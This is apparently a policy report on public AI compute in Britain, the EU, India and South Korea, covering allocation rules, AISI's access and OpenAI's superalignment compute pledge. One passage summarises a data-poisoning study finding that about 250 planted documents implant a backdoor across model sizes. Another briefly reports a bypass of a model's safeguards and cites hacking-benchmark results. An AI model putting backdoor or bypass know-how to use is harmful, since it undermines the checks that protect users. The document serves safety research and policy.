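In July 2024 AIRR had about 400 Intel chips in Cambridge, open to a few early users. A year later it had 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), gives both counts. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, ranked 11th in the world in November 2025 and went from funding to full operation in less than two years, according to *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* by BriCS, the university centre that runs it. In June 2026 Cambridge launched Zenith, which has roughly six times the performance of its predecessor.

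The government measures AIRR in AI exaFLOPS, each a quintillion low-precision operations a second. Isambard-AI raised the total from about 2 to 21. That figure is generous, since it works out to about 3,900 trillion operations a second for each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs, almost twice what Epoch AI lists for an H100, a chip of the same generation. Chip makers reach the higher number by assuming that the chip can skip half the values in a calculation because they are zero, which is rarely true in training. Isambard-AI is better counted as about 5,450 H100-equivalents, which is four times the number of H100-class GPUs on NAIRR's list and 0.3% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

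The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. More than £1 billion of it is for AIRR, which is to grow twentyfold to 420 exaFLOPS. That capacity, equal to twenty Isambard-AIs, would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Much of the growth will come late, because a new £750 million AIRR machine is not due until 2030. The roadmap also projects that demand for frontier compute will rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, so AIRR could meet its target and still fall further behind demand.

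### Who gets the hours

DSIT divides AIRR among general users, research on government priorities, and two bodies with guaranteed access: AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies with up to £500 million. DSIT sets no percentages for these shares, and the only available figures are in individual calls and announcements.

| Route | Who it serves | Published quantity |
|---|---|---|
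| Gateway | New users and small tests | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours each, for three months |
| Open access call, 2026 | Universities, companies, public bodies | Up to 8 million GPU-hours in total; 50,000 to 1.4 million each |
| Government-priority call | Science the government has chosen | 200,000 or 1 million GPU-hours each |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Companies the unit selects | Up to 1 million GPU-hours each |
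| AISI | Its own research and testing | None in the roadmap's guarantee |

*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the government's research funder UKRI, describes the small awards, and the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity* describes the priority awards. The open call is the only route in the table with a total, which equals about 17% of the 47.7 million GPU-hours that Isambard-AI could supply by running nonstop for a year (5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours).

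The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) uses an unusual form of merit review in which applicants review one another's proposals. Each applicant scores up to five proposals from a different pool, so their scores cannot affect their own ranking. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who fails to review on time. It then sorts proposals into three tiers and allocates compute hours to the top tier first, with any left over going to the middle tier. If applicants in a tier request more hours than remain, a partial lottery decides who receives them. UKRI and the science department, by then renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, make the final decision.

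This process is faster than NAIRR's review. The call closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August. The lottery also saves reviewers from ranking proposals they can't really tell apart. But all the reviewers want compute for similar work, so they have little reason to ask whether a whole line of research is dangerous.

Britain also handles scarcity in nearly the opposite way to Canada, which reduces almost everyone's GPU request. DSIT describes its principle as "inclusivity, but not equality" and prefers a few large projects to many small ones. The largest open-call award would occupy all of Isambard-AI for almost eleven days and provide half the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Awards this large raise a proliferation concern that NAIRR's smaller ones mostly avoid, especially since engineering biology is a priority field. One of the call's four scoring criteria covers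 ethical and responsible research, including how the team will manage problems, whereas none of NAIRR's six covers harm. The call gives AISI no role in checking the applications or the resulting models, though AISI would be well placed to do both.

The Sovereign AI Unit chooses its own users. Its first call, in 2025, asked applicants to show that a lack of compute, rather than a lack of expertise, was holding them back, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*. BriCS's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that companies in the unit's portfolio can now receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each. India and South Korea also give compute to chosen companies, as a later section describes.

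### What the AI Security Institute has

In 2023, UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* announced that the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, would have priority access to the resource for its safety work. The 2025 roadmap turned this into a dedicated track for evaluating models, red-teaming and analysing frontier risks. AISI decides how to use its share, so it does not have to persuade a panel of scientists that a test is worth running.

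AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), it received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and by January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. Those tests are weak evidence of AIRR's contribution, because an evaluator can often test a model on its developer's computers.

A study of data poisoning is better evidence. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, reports that AISI carried it out on Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Poisoning means planting documents in training data so that the model learns a backdoor. The researchers found that about 250 documents were enough, and the number barely changed as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Many had assumed that an attacker would need to control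 a fixed percentage of the data. Access to a finished model would not have helped the team find this out, because they had to train many models from scratch with different amounts of poisoned data.

AISI also supports outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which funds work on keeping AI systems under human control. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI can add cloud and API credits. At the launch the UK government offered up to £5 million of Amazon Web Services credits. If that is the total for all projects, it would buy roughly two million GPU-hours at November's H100 rental price, about 4% of the GPU-hours Isambard-AI can provide in a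 year.

The Alignment Project offers a modest amount of compute, but it can also pay salaries, which is a good combination. NAIRR gives compute to people who must find salaries elsewhere. The project's weakness is that OpenAI supplies £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and some of the research may embarrass OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI had earlier promised safety research a fifth of a much larger supply of compute. In July 2023 it formed a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that, over the following four years, OpenAI would give this problem 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

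*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, and that managers reassessed this budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. By then, both of the team's leaders had resigned and the company had disbanded it, less than a year into the four-year pledge. Tech Brew, summarising a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

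Kahn's sources were anonymous, but one of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when the other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive and then stopped working at the company, but the sixth said the problem had been there from the start. If the five are right, the reservation had depended on one executive's influence.

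It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording was so vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that got 1–2% in its first year was on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the compute to a problem that it expected many teams to work on, so it could count work done by other teams. These defences are possible but not very convincing, because a company that planned to deliver most of the compute later had little reason to disband the main team that would use it.

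Even if OpenAI had fully kept its pledge, the pledged compute would have become a shrinking share of its fleet, because the pledge covered only compute secured "to date". Judging by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, almost four times the size of Isambard-AI. Two years later, the fleet had grown seventeenfold, and the same 20,000 would have been little more than 1% of it.

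### What would make a reservation binding

| | OpenAI's pledge | AISI's share of AIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute secured by July 2023, with no published total | AIRR's capacity, with no stated percentage |
| Timetable | Four years, with no amount for each year | "Sustained" access, with no amount for any period |
| Who divides it up | OpenAI's managers | AISI |
| Outside check | None named | None named, but Parliament can ask |

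AISI's guarantee is stronger than OpenAI's in one way, because AISI controls the compute hours once it has them. But it is even vaguer about how many hours AISI will get, so nobody could show that the government had broken it.

A better rule would set the allocation as a percentage of current capacity over a short period. For example, AISI could be entitled to 10% of the GPU-hours that AIRR delivers each quarter. On Isambard-AI alone that would be about 1.2 million hours, or 545 chips running continuously, and the allocation would grow as AIRR grew. If the government instead promised 545 chips and AIRR then grew twentyfold, AISI would have 0.5% of the capacity.

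An auditor would need the operators' logs of hours requested, delivered and refused. Refusals matter because they were the clearest sign that OpenAI's team was short of compute. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, could do the audit. Members of Parliament already have a weaker tool in parliamentary questions. Narayan answered the one about chip numbers in six days, and a member could also ask how many hours AISI had used. Nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable right to an answer about its team's compute.

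Scheduling software can largely keep scarce chips reserved for AISI from sitting idle between tests. It can lend the unused hours to other users on condition that their jobs stop when AISI needs the chips. AIRR's terms already let UKRI and the department pause projects for urgent national requirements, and that power could be used to give AISI temporary extra compute before a risky model's release. An automatic entitlement would be safer, because the department would decide when to use the power and also has companies to promote through the Sovereign AI Unit.

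### What 5 megawatts can do

Isambard-AI runs on about 5 megawatts. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, its working unit of frontier compute, needs 130 to 180 megawatts and costs $3–5 billion. Such a cluster has 18 times as many chips as Isambard-AI but needs at least 26 times as much power, because each newer chip uses more electricity. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 cluster has about 550,000 GPUs.

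The table shows how long various jobs would take if each used all of Isambard-AI. The first row assumes 20 tokens of training data per parameter, six operations per parameter for each token, and chips that reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Job | GPU-hours | Time on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Train one 13-billion-parameter model | About 14,000 | Under 3 hours |
| Repeat DeepSeek V3's main training run | 2.8 million | 3 weeks |
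| Match 90 days of a 100,000-GPU cluster | 216 million | At least 4½ years |

Isambard-AI is therefore large enough for experiments that compare many small or medium-sized models, such as the poisoning study. It can also run very large models that others have trained. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fit in the memory of four of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes, although running the model quickly would take more. AISI's researchers could examine and alter such a model's internals without asking anyone's permission.

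Testing what a model does may take even less compute. AISI and its American counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot announced the model. On a benchmark of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that the ability to break into a weakly defended network unaided is no longer limited to a few closed models.

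AISI cannot use Isambard-AI to reproduce the training of a frontier model, so it cannot easily study behaviour that emerges only at that scale. More GPUs would not let it look inside a closed model either, because that requires the developer's consent. In a June 2026 debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told Parliament that AISI has early access to models because developers respect it. Respect is a fragile basis for safety oversight, and events that same month showed that even a developer's consent may not be enough.

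### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic objected that it had seen no evidence of a serious flaw.

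Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more restricted model. On 1 July international users regained access to Fable, with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski report that legal commentators regarded the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered chips and model weights.

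The order showed how quickly a government with a safety concern can stop a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but Commerce exercised its authority poorly. It published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The order's wording even covered AISI, a foreign body whose job is to find the sort of weakness that reportedly caused the alarm.

British companies that had built products on Fable lost access to it overnight, and Isambard-AI could not restore it. A state with some compute but no frontier developer can still prepare a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend domestic computers that run open-weight models for government and essential services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain already has suitable hardware in Isambard-AI, but it would also need to store the weights in advance, keep staff who can run them, and decide whose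 research stops in an emergency. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply priority users such as hospitals and power companies, but not the whole economy.

The substitute would be worse, as the results for Kimi K3 show, and people can remove an open model's safeguards. Its supply is also uncertain. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop releasing them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights rather than rely on downloading them later.

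Building a British equivalent would be far harder. Cosine, which the Sovereign AI programme supports, is training a coding model for British banks, defence companies and others. Hazell presents it as an answer to the Fable shutdown. But the programme's maximum award of GPU-hours would cost about $3 million at November's H100 rental price, while Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions. With public compute alone, a company could adapt an existing model or train one much smaller than a frontier model.

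A negotiated guarantee of access might be worth more to Britain than another cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to oppose sudden withdrawals, though it did not prevent this one. Britain can also offer AISI's testing, which both American developers and the US government have used. In return, it could ask for notice before a withdrawal and a standing exemption that lets AISI keep testing a model when everyone else is cut off.

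## The European Union: supercomputers shared by the states that pay for them

Britain paid for its public AI machines alone, while most of its neighbours pool their money through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. EuroHPC is the main working example of states sharing compute, so it is the closest thing to a trial of the "CERN for AI" proposals discussed in a later section.

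EuroHPC's governing board includes the European Commission and 38 participating states, eleven of them outside the EU, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU contributes up to €4.1 billion from its current long-term budget, and the participating states must at least match that. EuroHPC's strongest machine for AI is JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put it at about 24,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the size of Isambard-AI but 1.4% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

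### How the partners divide a machine

EuroHPC pays part of a machine's cost, the host country and any partners pay the rest, and each side gets a matching share of the computing time. EuroHPC manages 35% of the time on its smaller machines and up to 50% on the larger "pre-exascale" ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

EuroHPC holds half of the computing time on LUMI, a pre-exascale machine in Finland. The other half belongs to Finland and a group of partner countries, each of which receives hours in proportion to what it paid. A country that contributed a tenth of the group's money therefore gets 5% of LUMI's time. EuroHPC's access policy lets it give up to 30% of its own hours to companies for AI projects.

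| Share of LUMI | Who allocates it |
|---|---|
| Up to 15% | EuroHPC, to companies' AI projects |
| At least 35% | EuroHPC, to science and other uses |
| 50% | Finland and its partners, each by its own rules |

The 30% ceiling applies to EuroHPC's hours overall, so the split of its half on any one machine may differ from the table.

For the states, this arrangement is close to a sale, because a country that pays twice as much gets twice the hours. Price stops determining who gets hours only when EuroHPC and the countries distribute their shares to users.

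### Free time at the AI Factories

Companies and researchers who want EuroHPC computing time for AI apply through the AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with advice and training. EuroHPC has 19 AI Factories in 16 countries. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) listed ten that were still waiting for new systems in January.

There are three access routes for industry and one for research. *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre, sets out their terms. A node is one computer in a supercomputer, usually with four GPUs.

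| Route | Size of grant | Time to use it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3–12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| AI for science and EU projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after a cut-off date |

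All access is free. For the Playground, staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the job will run, then serve applicants in order of arrival, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access AI Factories*. The Fast Lane also serves applicants in order of arrival. Experts compare applications only for Large Scale grants, which have two cut-off dates a month. Companies that have won certain EU innovation awards skip the evaluation and get priority.

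This is much faster than NAIRR's two-week start-up route. A small company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour could have 50,000 GPU-hours within a week, soon enough to be useful around a model's release. The industrial routes are open only to companies, so a university group doing the same work could not get the hours that quickly.

The largest grant is 2.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $7 million on H100s at November's rental price and is 86% of what DeepSeek used for V3's main training run. Many of EuroHPC's GPUs are older and slower than the H100, but a start-up could still train a capable model from scratch at public expense. Britain's largest open-call award is 1.4 million hours.

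In return, users generally agree to acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, take part in events to share results and submit a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Unlike NAIRR's, these general conditions don't require a company to publish its findings, though individual calls can add requirements. The lack of a general publication requirement makes the subsidy more valuable to the company but less so to everyone else. It also avoids NAIRR's problem of a team having to publish a dangerous result.

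Eligibility depends more on where applicants are based than on their nationality. They must be established in an EU country, another participating state or a country associated with the EU's research programme. For the older machines, eligible countries include Britain, Israel, Switzerland, Tunisia, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

### The gigafactory plan

The AI Factories can support mostly medium-sized models, but the EU wants machines that can train frontier ones. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* gave EuroHPC the legal power to support "AI gigafactories", each with at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best AI Factory. EuroHPC opened a call for tenders on 30 July, with two categories called lots.

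| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

National governments must at least match the EU's money, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. If all seven projects reach their minimum size, they will have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about what SpaceXAI alone used at the end of 2025.

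Only the initial phase has secure funding, with €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from the states. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. In each phase, the EU may pay no more than 17% of a project's spending on computing equipment, so a large project would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. The tender estimates the total investment at €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory. Even if a €5 billion project spent everything on computing equipment, the EU could pay at most €850 million.

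Three weeks before bids for the gigafactories were due on 12 November, nobody had submitted one, and the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean there is little interest, because bidders for large contracts tend to file at the last moment. An informal call in 2025 had drawn 77 proposals, as ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports. In November EuroHPC gave the medium projects until February so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). When the call opened, EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to see them operating within 18 months.

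### How EuroHPC will choose the sites

A site needs a consortium to build it and a government to back it. The lead member must be under European control, and the facility must be in an EU country that has committed money in advance. EuroHPC's governing board then ranks the bids with the help of independent experts. They score:

- the technical plan, including energy efficiency and experience
- the likely effect on European AI and on the EU's independence
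- the finances and business model
- the number of chips and the quality of the services
- the price per chip-hour that the bidder offers to public users

This contest between suppliers decides who will own the compute, but EuroHPC has not yet written most of the rules on who may use the public's share.

Governments have a lot of influence before the experts review any bids. Eighteen EU countries signed the joint purchasing agreement (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026). *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that five of them (Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain) backed plans for the largest sites. There are three places for sites of that size. EuroHPC also expects the seven gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, so a strong bid may count for less if its country already has a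 winner.

### Where commercial sale takes over

The EuroHPC regulation allowed two forms of public support. The EU and the states could pay for part of the computing equipment and receive a matching share of its time, or they could promise to buy time once the machine was running. The tender uses the second form. A consortium raises the capital, builds the site and sells most of the capacity to any customers it can find, while public authorities pay for their time in regular installments over a period such as five years, at a price fixed in advance.

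The public's share of the capacity therefore depends on the price. Suppose an H100-equivalent costs €2.50 an hour, the states match the EU's money exactly and the contract lasts five years. A large gigafactory at its initial size can supply 1.75 billion GPU-hours in that time (40,000 × 8,760 × 5). The public's €400 million would buy 160 million of them, or 9%. For a medium gigafactory, the share would be 7%. If the expansion money arrived in full and bought time on the larger machines for five years, the shares would be 18% for the large gigafactory and 12% for the medium one.

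The form of support rejected in the tender could have given the public up to 34% of the computing time, because the EU and the states could each have paid 17% of the equipment cost while the consortium still covered the running costs. To give the public 34% of a large gigafactory's initial capacity for €400 million, an operator would have to charge about €0.67 an hour. The scoring rewards low prices, but a price that low is unlikely while H100s rent for nearly $3 an hour.

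The public share is still allocated by rule. EuroHPC's governing board will set the conditions for the EU's part, which must be free for public bodies, for companies' work on EU-funded research, and for small and growing companies' own innovation. Everyone else pays the commercial rate. The board must also reserve some capacity for EU-funded research projects.

Nine per cent of a large machine would still provide 32 million GPU-hours a year, enough to repeat DeepSeek V3's main training run eleven times. But training a frontier model requires many chips at once, and the tender requires operators to give public users a single block of capacity for such jobs only "on a best-efforts basis", by agreement with customers who may be paying more.

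### Fairness to poorer members

The argument for dividing computing time by contribution is that governments would not pay otherwise. A finance ministry can tell its parliament exactly what the money bought, and no country gets time that others paid for. No committee has to decide which country deserves more, a question on which 38 governments would be unlikely to agree.

The same payment is a heavier burden on a small economy. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). A German bid for a large site needs the same amount, but Germany's economy is about fifteen times the size of Portugal's. A country that can't find the money can't host a gigafactory, even if it has cheap electricity and good engineers.

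Several features soften this. The EU's own share comes from a budget to which richer members contribute more, and users in any member state can apply for it. Governments could put money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund towards their contributions if they transferred it by the end of August 2026. They can also combine their contributions, and the tender gives the example of one state paying €120 million and another €80 million. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint bid by Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton. Several of EuroHPC's smaller machines are in less wealthy members such as Bulgaria and Portugal.

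The countries that stayed out of the purchasing agreement included poorer members, Bulgaria and Romania, and richer ones, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Some of the reluctance was about the plan itself. The Council of the European Union (2026) recorded a statement in which ten governments, including those of France, Germany and the Netherlands, supported gigafactories but raised concerns about "several critical issues" that they wanted to resolve before the call.

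The EU's common share is probably the best protection for poorer members, but only if their researchers and companies apply for it and win. Under the regulation, the board must act if the hours given to different types of user are out of proportion to demand. A country with few AI companies generates little demand, so it could receive almost nothing without triggering that rule. It would be better to compare each country's hours with its number of researchers or small technology companies, and have the AI Factories' advisers look for applicants in countries where the ratio is low.

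### Oversight and the AI Act

The tender requires gigafactories to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and to screen all their users. A public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that pay, will monitor the types of user and check the screening. Operators need its approval before giving access to a foreign customer who might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. The screening also covers customers of any cloud company that rents part of the site, which is an advance on NAIRR.

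The screening mainly concerns who the customer is. A European company whose ownership raises no concerns could pass it and then train a model that helps people write malware. The gigafactory tender also allows projects with both military and civilian uses, under stricter security.

The AI Act regulates the models people build. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it requires the developer of such a model to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. The largest AI Factory grant provides about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations on H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a third of the threshold. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass it in three days.

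The Commission has an unusual opportunity to learn about large training runs before they start, because it will both enforce the AI Act and sit on the body that supervises the gigafactories. A gigafactory's operator knows when a customer books enough capacity to cross the Act's compute threshold. If the operator's contract required it to give advance notice of such runs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, officials would not have to rely on developers to report themselves. The governance body's duties under the tender cover users, ownership and strategy, but not this kind of reporting.

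The regulation would also let EuroHPC reserve compute for safety testing. The board can set special access rules for projects that are strategic or related to security, and work by or for the AI Office could qualify as either. Operators must file an annual audit with data on how the EU's computing time was used, so outsiders could check this reserved time more easily than they can check AISI's unspecified share of the British machines.

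One provision, however, could increase proliferation. EuroHPC may give free supercomputer time to European projects that develop "open-frontier" models, chosen in an EU-wide competition. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. If they do so by publishing the weights, European taxpayers could pay for a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw. The competition's rules could require independent tests before release, which would cost very little compared with the training run.

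### Is it a good bargain?

Supporters of the gigafactories can point out that the public pays only once a machine works. If a consortium runs out of money or builds late, its investors bear the loss. A price fixed in advance also protects public users when rents jump, as they did in September. And the EU gets far more capacity on its territory, under its own law, than €10 billion could build. That might matter to a hospital or ministry, given how quickly the United States withdrew Fable.

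The critics' best argument, made by the European think tank Open Future in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), is that a gigafactory needs large buyers to be viable, and the likeliest are the American cloud companies whose dominance the plan is supposed to reduce. The tender allows these companies to rent capacity and run it themselves, and exempts their services from its general conditions on European control. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, had asked for priority for European users and limits on foreign cloud companies. But bidders only have to present a plan for broadening their customer base over time. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) notes that the chips will also come from America, which leaves the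 sites exposed to US export policy.

Another way to judge the plan is by how much compute it gives to people who could not otherwise afford it. At €2.50 an hour, €10 billion buys 4 billion GPU-hours, or about 91,000 H100s running for five years. On the tender's cost estimate, the same money could build two gigafactories outright, with at least 150,000 H100-equivalents between them. The public would also have to pay for electricity and staff, and would bear the risk that the machines went out of date. Even so, the comparison suggests that the plan is better at attracting private data centres to Europe than at supplying compute to researchers and small companies. More machines on the LUMI model, where public bodies allocate all the hours, would probably help those users more.

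## India and South Korea: GPUs for companies building national models

India and South Korea give large blocks of GPUs to companies that promise to build "sovereign" models, which a country's own organisations can train, run and change without a foreign supplier's permission. India takes applications and pays part or all of the successful companies' computing bills, much as Britain's Sovereign AI Unit gives free computing hours to companies it selects. South Korea runs a contest in which the government gives GPUs to several teams and periodically eliminates the weakest.

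The two programmes have cost about the same so far. *Number of Our Users*, a page on IndiaAI's portal, put the subsidies allocated by May 2026 at ₹13.3 billion, or about $150 million. South Korea had spent about 200 billion won, also close to $150 million, by the time it began to reconsider its contest in September, according to Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). India spread its money over more than 200 projects, while South Korea concentrated its spending on six teams.

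### How India sets the price

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹104 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years, more than 40% of it for compute, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). The government held a tender in which cloud companies offered GPU time at fixed rates, rather than buying the chips itself. In March 2025 it opened a portal where approved users can order that time.

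The tender worked well at first. The government wanted 10,000 GPUs, and bidders offered 14,517 at the lowest-bid, or "L1", rates. The average was ₹115 per GPU-hour, according to a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament (2025). Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, compared this with a world price of $2.50–3. At the exchange rate he used, about ₹86 to the dollar, the Indian average was $1.34.

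The government then pays 40% of an eligible user's bill, which brings ₹115 down to ₹69. By February 2026 the portal offered more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. That is about 75 cents, a quarter of what an H100 rented for in November.

However, few users can expect a top chip at that price. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists a machine with eight of the older A100s at about ₹3,176 an hour on demand in March 2026, or ₹397 ($4.60) per GPU. Even with 40% off, each GPU would cost more than three times the advertised ₹65. That average probably includes much cheaper chips and discounted rates for users who commit for months.

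### What a subsidy is worth

The Indian government pays the whole compute bill for companies that build foundation models and 40% of the bill for other users, according to an unnamed source in Outlook Business's *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

Suppose a company wins 1,000 GPUs for six months, or 4.38 million GPU-hours, at the tender's average price. The table compares its bill with the cost of renting H100s at November's market price.

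| Terms | State pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Open market | Nothing | $12.9 million |
| Portal without subsidy | Nothing | $5.9 million |
| Portal with 40% subsidy | $2.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Portal with 100% subsidy | $5.9 million | Nothing |

A company with the 40% subsidy saves $9.4 million, of which $7 million comes from the tender price. The cloud companies bear that $7 million, because they could charge more elsewhere. The difference was smaller when they bid, but rents have since risen. In October 2026, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* reported that suppliers were likely to look for customers abroad. India may therefore have to raise its rates or lose capacity from the portal, unless its contracts hold the suppliers to their bids.

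The award in this example is also large enough to matter for proliferation, because it provides more than 1.5 times the GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for V3's main training run.

### Who gets the GPUs

Universities, start-ups, small businesses and public bodies can apply to the portal, but IndiaAI must approve them. Foundation-model builders go through a separate selection. The Press Information Bureau reports that the mission received more than 500 proposals and chose 12 organisations in the first two phases, among them Sarvam AI, Gnani AI, Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 model proposals and approved subsidised compute for 237 projects, according to the news agency ANI's report *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

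Sarvam is the most prominent recipient. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government was set to acquire 1–2% of Sarvam through convertible instruments (which later turn into shares) tied to the government's compute support. Sarvam was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, which would make the stake worth $15–30 million. If the shares are worth about as much as the subsidy, Sarvam received between a tenth and a fifth of all the subsidies allocated by May. This estimate is rough because such instruments often convert at a discount.

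The programme's published totals are hard to reconcile. ANI reports that the 237 projects were approved for 9.3 million GPU-hours, an average of about 39,000 each. But *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, counted 15,114 GPUs in use in February. Running nonstop, those GPUs would use 9.3 million GPU-hours in 26 days. At least one of the figures must measure something other than what it appears to, and outsiders can't tell from these totals whether a few companies received most of the compute.

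### Empty machines

India's chips were slow to arrive. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business's *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

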